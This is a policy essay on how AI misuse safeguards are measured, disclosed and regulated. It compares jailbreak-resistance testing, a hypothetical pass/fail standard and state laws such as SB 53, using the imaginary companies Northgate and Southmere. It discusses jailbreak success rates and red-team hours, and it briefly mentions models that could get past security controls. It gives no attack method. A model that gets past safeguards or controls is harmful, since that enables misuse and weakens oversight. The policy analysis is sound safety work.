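Los Angeles diners could compare two restaurants because the same inspectorate had scored both, but readers of two system cards usually can't compare the models' safeguards. Suppose Northgate reports that 1% of jailbreak attempts succeed, while a competitor reports that attackers succeeded on 5% of requests after 200 attempts at each. If attempts on Northgate's model succeeded independently of one another, an attacker who made 200 of them would have about an 87% chance of getting through, so the competitor's safeguards would be far stronger despite the higher reported percentage.

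GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* concludes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. It recommends shared benchmarks, with separate results for different biological risks and standard reporting of how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards. It also recommends separate reports for each major way a company offers a model, since the same model may have strong filters in a public chat app and weaker ones for selected business customers.

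One overall figure can hide large differences even within a single product. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's tests, that testers needed 5 hours to get help with biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful content. If a company published an average of the two, readers would underestimate the safeguards against biological misuse and overestimate those against other harmful content.

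Shared tests are starting to appear. FAR.AI's leaderboard counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* introduces an early version of another benchmark, which measures how much a model's safety declines under attack. Developers can't yet convert scores between the two, and SB 53 doesn't require them to report either score.

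A shared test could also create the problem that Dranove and his co-authors found in hospitals, where surgeons can improve their death rates by avoiding sick patients. Northgate could similarly improve its jailbreak score by making its model refuse any question about viruses, but vaccine researchers would then lose a useful tool. GovAI therefore recommends that companies also report how often their safeguards block harmless requests. Northgate could still train its filters on the benchmark's own attacks, so the testers would have to keep some of them secret, as FAR.AI already does.

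### Who can act on a safeguard report

Customers put much less pressure on AI companies to improve misuse safeguards than diners put on restaurants to improve hygiene. Avoiding a dirty restaurant protects a diner's health, but avoiding a model with weak safeguards does not stop an attacker from using it against the customer.

Investors could put some pressure on AI companies to improve their safeguards, as they seem to have done with companies that reported toxic releases. They could use pollution figures to judge likely clean-up costs and lawsuits. They might similarly take a poor jailbreak result as a sign that a company faces a government order or a suspended product. But investors would need a figure they could compare across companies, and they would care about the harm only as far as it might cost the company money.

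Governments are a more promising audience than businesses such as banks or retailers, which mostly lack a government's interest in public safety. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require a minimum standard when they buy AI systems, or use the results to decide which models need the most testing. To enforce a minimum standard, a government would have to be willing to turn down a cheaper or more capable model that fell short of the standard.

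Journalists, researchers and advocacy groups read the reports most closely, but they rely on others to act. Their work did get companies' retreat from earlier promises into the news. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported to a general audience that voluntary safety rules were eroding before governments had a durable replacement. xAI publicised a good biology refusal score for Grok 4.6, which shows that companies pay some attention to comparisons, though they naturally choose to publicise the ones they win.

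These readers may also see less in future. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which examines 13 organisations, warns that information disclosed under voluntary commitments and recent laws is increasingly shared in private. Confidential reports can still be useful if the recipient has the power to act on them, but Cal OES mostly lacks that power.

### Whether anyone can check

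Weak checks are a concern for safeguard reports, as they are for the Toxics Release Inventory, because AI developers also measure their own performance. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that a developer could understate its risks if no outsider can check its account. It still considers developers to have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because SB 53 requires them to publish how they assess and reduce risks from internal use.

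That argument is fairly persuasive about outright lies, which an employee could expose and the attorney general could punish, but less so about omissions. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, which covers training-data disclosure laws, argues that a developer may rationally break a disclosure rule if full disclosure would expose it to more serious liability. The same could happen with safeguards. SB 53 doesn't require a company to publish a bad test result, and publishing one gives customers, investors and prosecutors something to use against it.

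Outsiders can at least test released models themselves, which they could not do with most factories. Anyone with an account can try to jailbreak a chatbot, within the company's terms of use, and FAR.AI ranked four chatbots without access to internal records. Such testing gives the public a partial check on safeguards even where the law doesn't provide one.

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If those auditors test safeguards directly and use a common method, they could do much of what the restaurant inspectors did in Los Angeles. If they only review paperwork, the effect may be closer to that of Responsible Care.

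### Whether disclosure helps attackers

Unlike a restaurant hygiene grade, a report about safeguards might help someone defeat what it describes. The danger comes mainly from publishing a working method, since test figures alone don't reveal how the testers got past the safeguards.

FAR.AI's leaderboard shows that Grok 4.5 is the cheapest of the four models to break, and that its defences against cyber misuse can be broken for $24. This could save attackers some time, but FAR.AI expects attackers refused by one model to try several others anyway, so they could learn roughly the same thing in an afternoon. Regulators, customers and the public would have much more trouble finding this out without the ranking.

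Software security offers some evidence that publicity leads to faster repairs. Ashish Arora and colleagues (2010) found that disclosing a software flaw made the vendor about two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that AI companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them. As chief executive of FAR.AI, Gleave has a professional interest in easier reporting, though the problem he describes affects anyone who tests models independently.

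The comparison with software has limits, because a programmer can often remove a flaw completely, while a new filter may block one version of a jailbreak and miss a slightly different one. Developers of open-weight models also can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. In both cases, publishing the method could help attackers long after the developer has responded.

These are good reasons to tell the developer first and to withhold the method until a fix works, or indefinitely if no fix is possible. A company could also reasonably delay publishing its test figures for a few weeks if they would draw attackers to a weakness it was still repairing.

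## The same cases under a safeguard performance standard

A state with a shared jailbreak test could require models to pass it, as well as publishing the results. None of the three states has such a rule. The rule described below is hypothetical, but developers and outside testers already use most of its parts.

### One standard in full

| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| Models covered | Any model that can give expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon, whatever its developer's revenue |
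| Harmful requests | 50 requests about such weapons, which the testers keep secret and partly replace every six months |
| Human attack | Four experts share forty hours of work and attack the product that customers use, with its filters and account monitoring on |
| Automated attack | 300 attempts, each pairing a random harmful request with a random technique from a library of known jailbreaks |
| Tester | A licensed laboratory that the state assigns and the developer pays for |
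| Pass mark | No jailbreak works on half or more of the requests, no automated attempt succeeds, and the model answers at least 190 of 200 legitimate biology and chemistry questions |
| Retests | The automated attack before any change to the model or its filters; the full test before release, every six months, and within 14 days of a credible report of a new jailbreak |
| Failure | The developer cannot release the model or the change. If customers already use the model, the developer has 30 days to repair it, and must then block biology and chemistry questions until it passes |

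The test includes legitimate questions so that Northgate can't pass with a model that refuses to discuss viruses at all. The state assigns the laboratory because a developer might choose a weak one.

Because the standard would apply to models based on what they can do, it would cover a company with a dangerous model but few customers. SB 53 does not count such a company as large. But the standard would also require an extra test to decide which models have the dangerous capability. Hacking would need a separate standard, since defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers.

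### What a pass would prove

A model fails the automated attack test if any of the 300 attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent, a model with a true attack success rate of 1% still has about a 5% chance of passing (0.99³⁰⁰). Passing therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate is below about 1%.

Ruling out a lower rate takes many more attempts. A good approximation is to divide 3 by the rate.

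| Success rate to rule out | Attempts needed, with no success |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 |

Automated attempts cost little to run, so a state could require 3,000. But a rule that allows no successes also rejects some good models by chance. A model with a true rate of 0.1% has about a 26% chance of failing the 300-attempt test. A weak model can also pass by luck. If Northgate could repeat the test ten times, a model with a 1% rate would have about a 40% chance of passing at least once. The legislature would have to decide whether a developer may retry without changing anything, and whether earlier failures count.

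The calculation also assumes that the attempts are a fair sample of the attacks the model will face. Attempts using techniques from a library reveal little about techniques nobody has invented yet, so the standard includes human experts.

The result of a safeguard test depends heavily on who the testers are. One group of testers took an average of 229 hours to find each universal jailbreak for GPT-5.3-Codex's filter, while another took about 10. If discoveries came at random at those rates, a forty-hour test would find nothing, and the model would pass, 84% of the time with the slower testers and 2% of the time with the faster ones.

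Forty hours may also be more than most models can withstand today. The UK AI Security Institute broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours, but Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards in 74 hours. A forty-hour requirement might therefore keep either most leading models or hardly any of them off the market. A legislature could instead start at five hours and let an agency raise the requirement as safeguards improve.

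### Four situations under both designs

The table compares the imaginary standard with the framework laws. Southmere is a second imaginary company, a careless rival of Northgate.

| Situation | Performance standard | Framework laws |
|---|---|---|
| Northgate's safeguards weaken after an update | The laboratory usually finds out before the change takes effect, and the old version stays in place | Perhaps no official finds out. Northgate breaks the law only if it skips a retest it promised |
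| A stranger finds a jailbreak after release | The laboratory checks the report within 14 days, and Northgate then has 30 days for repairs | Northgate need not report it unless it causes serious harm, and sets its own timetable for repairs |
| Southmere promises little and keeps its word | The laboratory breaks the model before release, and Southmere cannot sell it | Southmere has complied, and the model stays on sale |
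| Northgate promises a lot and falls short | Northgate passes and faces no penalty | The attorney general may find out after release, and can seek up to $1 million in California |

In the update case, Northgate loosens a filter because vaccine researchers complained about refusals. If the change raises the success rate from almost nothing to 3%, the automated attack will almost certainly detect it. A rise to 0.5% would go undetected about one time in five. A filter that still stopped every known technique but failed against new ones would pass, and the experts might not discover the weakness until the next six-monthly test.

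Northgate might not have to publish a new transparency report under SB 53. A filter is a separate program, so the company could argue that the model has not changed. Outside researchers might notice the weaker safeguards within days and embarrass Northgate, but the company would have no duty to restore the old filter unless its framework required it to.

Neither SB 53 nor the performance standard does much to speed up the discovery of a jailbreak after release. Once a jailbreak is found, SB 53 leaves the response to the company. Most companies would repair the model anyway, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The standard's deadline matters for a company that would rather wait, but a working jailbreak could still remain in public use for up to 44 days. A shorter deadline would encourage hasty, narrow repairs, and no deadline helps with open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

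Southmere's framework requires two hours of outside testing but specifies no result that would stop a release. The testers get past the model's safeguards in the first hour, the managers note the result, and the company releases the model. Only the performance standard would stop this release. Even an Illinois auditor would find nothing wrong, because the audits confirm companies' "compliance with their own standards", as NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) puts it.

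Northgate, by contrast, has promised to withhold any model that experts can break within 100 hours. Its testers break one in the 70th hour, and it releases the model anyway. The state's laboratory fails to break the model in 40 hours, so Northgate passes the standard. It has still violated SB 53, and its own test report would prove it, but the attorney general would first need a reason to ask for that report.

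The framework laws therefore penalise Northgate, whose safeguards lasted seventy hours, but not Southmere, whose safeguards lasted less than one hour. This is backwards as a way of preventing biological attacks. A defender of the laws could reply that Northgate is penalised for misleading people who relied on its promise, and that no company's promises would mean much without such penalties. That is a good reason to keep the duty to follow a framework, but it is not a reason to let Southmere sell its model.

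### What a required minimum would add

FAR.AI's tests are the best evidence that a minimum performance standard would improve safeguards. The companies with the weakest safeguards could have copied defences their competitors already used, but having to publish a framework had not led them to do so. A minimum standard would have given them a much stronger reason to copy those defences.

A performance standard would also give more careful companies, such as Google DeepMind, less reason to relax their safeguards. DeepMind considers other public models when it judges its own safeguards, and the standard would set a minimum for its competitors. The effect would be incomplete, because people could still download open-weight models from developers outside the state's jurisdiction.

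Enforcement would also be simpler. The attorney general would need the laboratory's report and the release date, and would not have to argue about the meaning of "robust" or prove what managers believed. Outsiders could attack the model and report a likely failure without access to the company's records. Developers could still choose their methods, since the standard does not require any particular filter or kind of training.

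### What a standard would miss

The library of known jailbreaks would become outdated fastest, because developers can train their filters on the same techniques. After a year, 300 failed attempts might show only that Northgate had trained its filters on the library. Keeping the requests secret would only partly solve this problem. The laboratory attacks the product that customers use, so its requests pass through Northgate's own servers, where the company could record them and train on them. The state would need to forbid this and replace the requests often enough that the company would gain little by cheating.

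Human experts can keep up with new attacks, but their results will not stay comparable over time. As better AI tools help them find jailbreaks faster, forty hours of testing in 2028 may be much harder to pass than forty hours in 2026. A harder test might be good for the public, since criminals will have better tools too. But a company could fail with the same safeguards that passed the year before, and investors would find it hard to plan around a limit that tightened unpredictably.

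A pass mark can also discourage better safeguards. If the standard required forty hours, a company whose model lasts sixty would have no legal reason to keep it at sixty. Customers might take a pass as proof that the model is safe in general, although the test covers only one kind of misuse.

Framework laws cover problems that no test of a public product would find. Anthropic's biological misuse filters did not run on contractors' chats for almost a year, and the public version could have passed the test that whole time. A framework must also address the security of model weights, internal use and the response to incidents. A developer can revise its framework as soon as it learns of a new danger, while a legislature might take a year or more to amend a statute. AEI's defence of mandated transparency depends largely on this difference in speed.

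The argument from speed is strong against a detailed standard for everything a model does, but weaker against one for a narrow category of misuse, such as help with biological weapons. A state could adopt a standard for that category and keep its framework law for everything else.

### What OpenAI asked California to add

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI instead asked California to add required practices to SB 53. The Next Web reports that OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potentially serious incidents. OpenAI defined such incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to prevent models from getting around a company's internal controls.

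This would have been directly relevant to the Hugging Face attack, but it would not have changed any of the four situations above. The proposed monitoring duty does not cover users who jailbreak a released chatbot, and neither request sets a level of jailbreak resistance.

The proposal would still make SB 53 stricter, because a company could no longer satisfy that part of the law by describing what it already did. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI said tighter security for training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which sells AI control systems, argued that such costs could be a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller rivals. OpenAI had made a similar argument against state rules a year earlier, warning Newsom that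 early-stage companies often cannot absorb compliance costs.

Kimura also accepted that the protections might be necessary. His objection is weaker if the new duties apply only to large frontier developers, but it would matter more if California extended them to smaller companies. A safeguard standard raises the same problem because a startup would have to pay for the same forty hours of testing as OpenAI. The state could reduce the burden by charging fees in proportion to revenue.

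OpenAI's larger aim is a national law, and its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, wants it to include mandatory safety standards and a way to pause development. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the company asked Congress in September for "mandatory, capability-based" requirements. That phrase would fit a rule that, like the imaginary standard, applies to models with a certain dangerous ability, but it would also fit a rule that only required companies with such models to write better plans.

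OpenAI's June blueprint for federal law leans towards requiring plans rather than a performance standard. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), it would write the approach of SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 into federal law and override state laws. It would also strengthen the federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. California could then probably not set its own required level of resistance to misuse. Unless the Center had the power to set one, the country would have a national framework law but no required level of resistance.

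### Publishing results and auditing company targets

A state could require every large developer to take the same test and publish the result, without setting a pass mark. GovAI recommends something close to this, with shared benchmarks and standard reporting, but a legislature or regulator would have to make it compulsory. Southmere could still release its model, but it would have to disclose that experts had broken its safeguards in under an hour. The state could collect results for a year or two before deciding what to require. An outdated test would also do less damage, because a good score would not be official permission to sell the model.

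New York may soon have some of the necessary expertise. In *New York will independently test AI models*, Shanklin (2026) reports that the state's research centre will check AI companies' work rather than rely on their claims. If the centre published jailbreak results in a common format, it would resemble the Los Angeles restaurant inspectors more closely than anything in the three framework laws does.

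Companies could instead set their own numbers and have auditors check them. Illinois has audits but does not require companies to set numbers. California has begun to build a profession that could check them. On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which sets up a registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The state must establish the registry by 1 January 2029, after which unregistered people may not carry out covered audits.

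Both laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Since SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework, an audit of that duty would start from the company's promises. Under the more ambitious July version of SB 813, a state commission would write both minimum compliance standards and "advanced safety standards" for systems that substantially exceed the legal requirements, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. An advanced standard could include a jailbreak test, but a company like Southmere would have little reason to apply for it.

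The Business Software Alliance, an industry association, opposed the two bills, arguing that California would create its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both bills. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* reports that the company also backed a third bill, which would make AI models follow federal screening standards against biological threats. That bill is closer to misuse safeguards than OpenAI's August request, but a duty to screen does not itself set how well the screening must resist people who try to get past it.

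Audited targets would help most in the case where Northgate promised 100 hours and fell short, because an auditor could find the test report without waiting for a tip. They would do little about Southmere, which could promise to withstand one minute of attack if the law required it to choose a number. If numbers were optional, audits would give companies another reason not to set any, and xAI has already dropped its own ceiling.

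### Minimum content and the power to reject

Arnold and Llerena have proposed minimum requirements for risk assessments, and DIGIT might be able to require every framework to include a test result that would stop a release. Southmere could still choose a result so extreme that no model would reach it, but readers would see that it had.

To prevent that choice, a regulator would need the power to reject the framework. Coglianese and Crum list official approval of plans as a possible feature of a strong management rule. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) analysed a proposed ballot measure that would take a step toward this by giving an independent AI Safety Commission authority to regulate frontier companies.

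This power would let officials respond to new attacks without waiting for the legislature. They could reject Southmere's two-hour test this year and ask for better defences against a new technique next year. But they would need a criterion. If the law only required them to reject "inadequate" frameworks, companies would challenge their decisions and lobby for lenient ones. If the regulator used a jailbreak test to decide, it would in effect be applying a performance standard. Approval could also protect a company later, since Northgate might answer a lawsuit by pointing out that the state had accepted its plan.

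### Proposals for state-set standards

California's government has moved towards setting a minimum itself. In *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, Kuang (2026) reports that on 18 September 2026 the governor ordered two agencies to recommend how to require outside evaluators at AI companies, independent verification of SB 53 frameworks and a kill switch like the one in the bill he had vetoed.

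The resulting report came out on 18 November. The Governor of California's summary says the state, "not companies themselves", should set baseline standards for all AI companies. Companies would undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The report also recommends a power to limit AI that designs its own successors.

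The Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026) collects supporters' reactions. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI, praised the combination of government-defined minimum standards and independent checks. It also agreed that a company that spends heavily on AI research should count as a large frontier developer whatever its revenue, which would extend the definition to companies with many investors and few customers. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project wrote that the report calls for evaluators inside companies and for state authority to require corrective action.

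Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI approved of the section on verification organisations but noted that it leaves some central questions to the legislature, including who selects and pays these organisations. For jailbreak tests, those choices could matter as much as the pass mark, since most models would pass a forty-hour test by a weak team.

These recommendations need legislation. California's governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, said he would work with the legislature from January to put "robust standards" and independent verification into law. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that Newsom planned an executive order so agencies could begin preparing for the new laws before they pass.

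On 7 December, lawmakers introduced a package that would create safety standards, require emergency shutdown plans and temporarily ban self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). "Safety standards" could mean a measured level of resistance or a list of procedures. A required level of resistance would stop Southmere from selling a model that testers had broken in an hour, but a required procedure, such as hiring testers before each release, would not.

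A proposed successor to New York's RAISE Act would require audits by state-licensed auditors and give regulators more authority to examine how companies develop models, and it might also limit the computing power companies use (StateScoop, *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*, 2026). Hochul plans to make AI regulation a key topic of her State of the State address (Wilson, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*, 2026). Licensing would let New York exclude weak auditors, but auditors would still need a standard to apply, and the current act supplies only the company's own standard.
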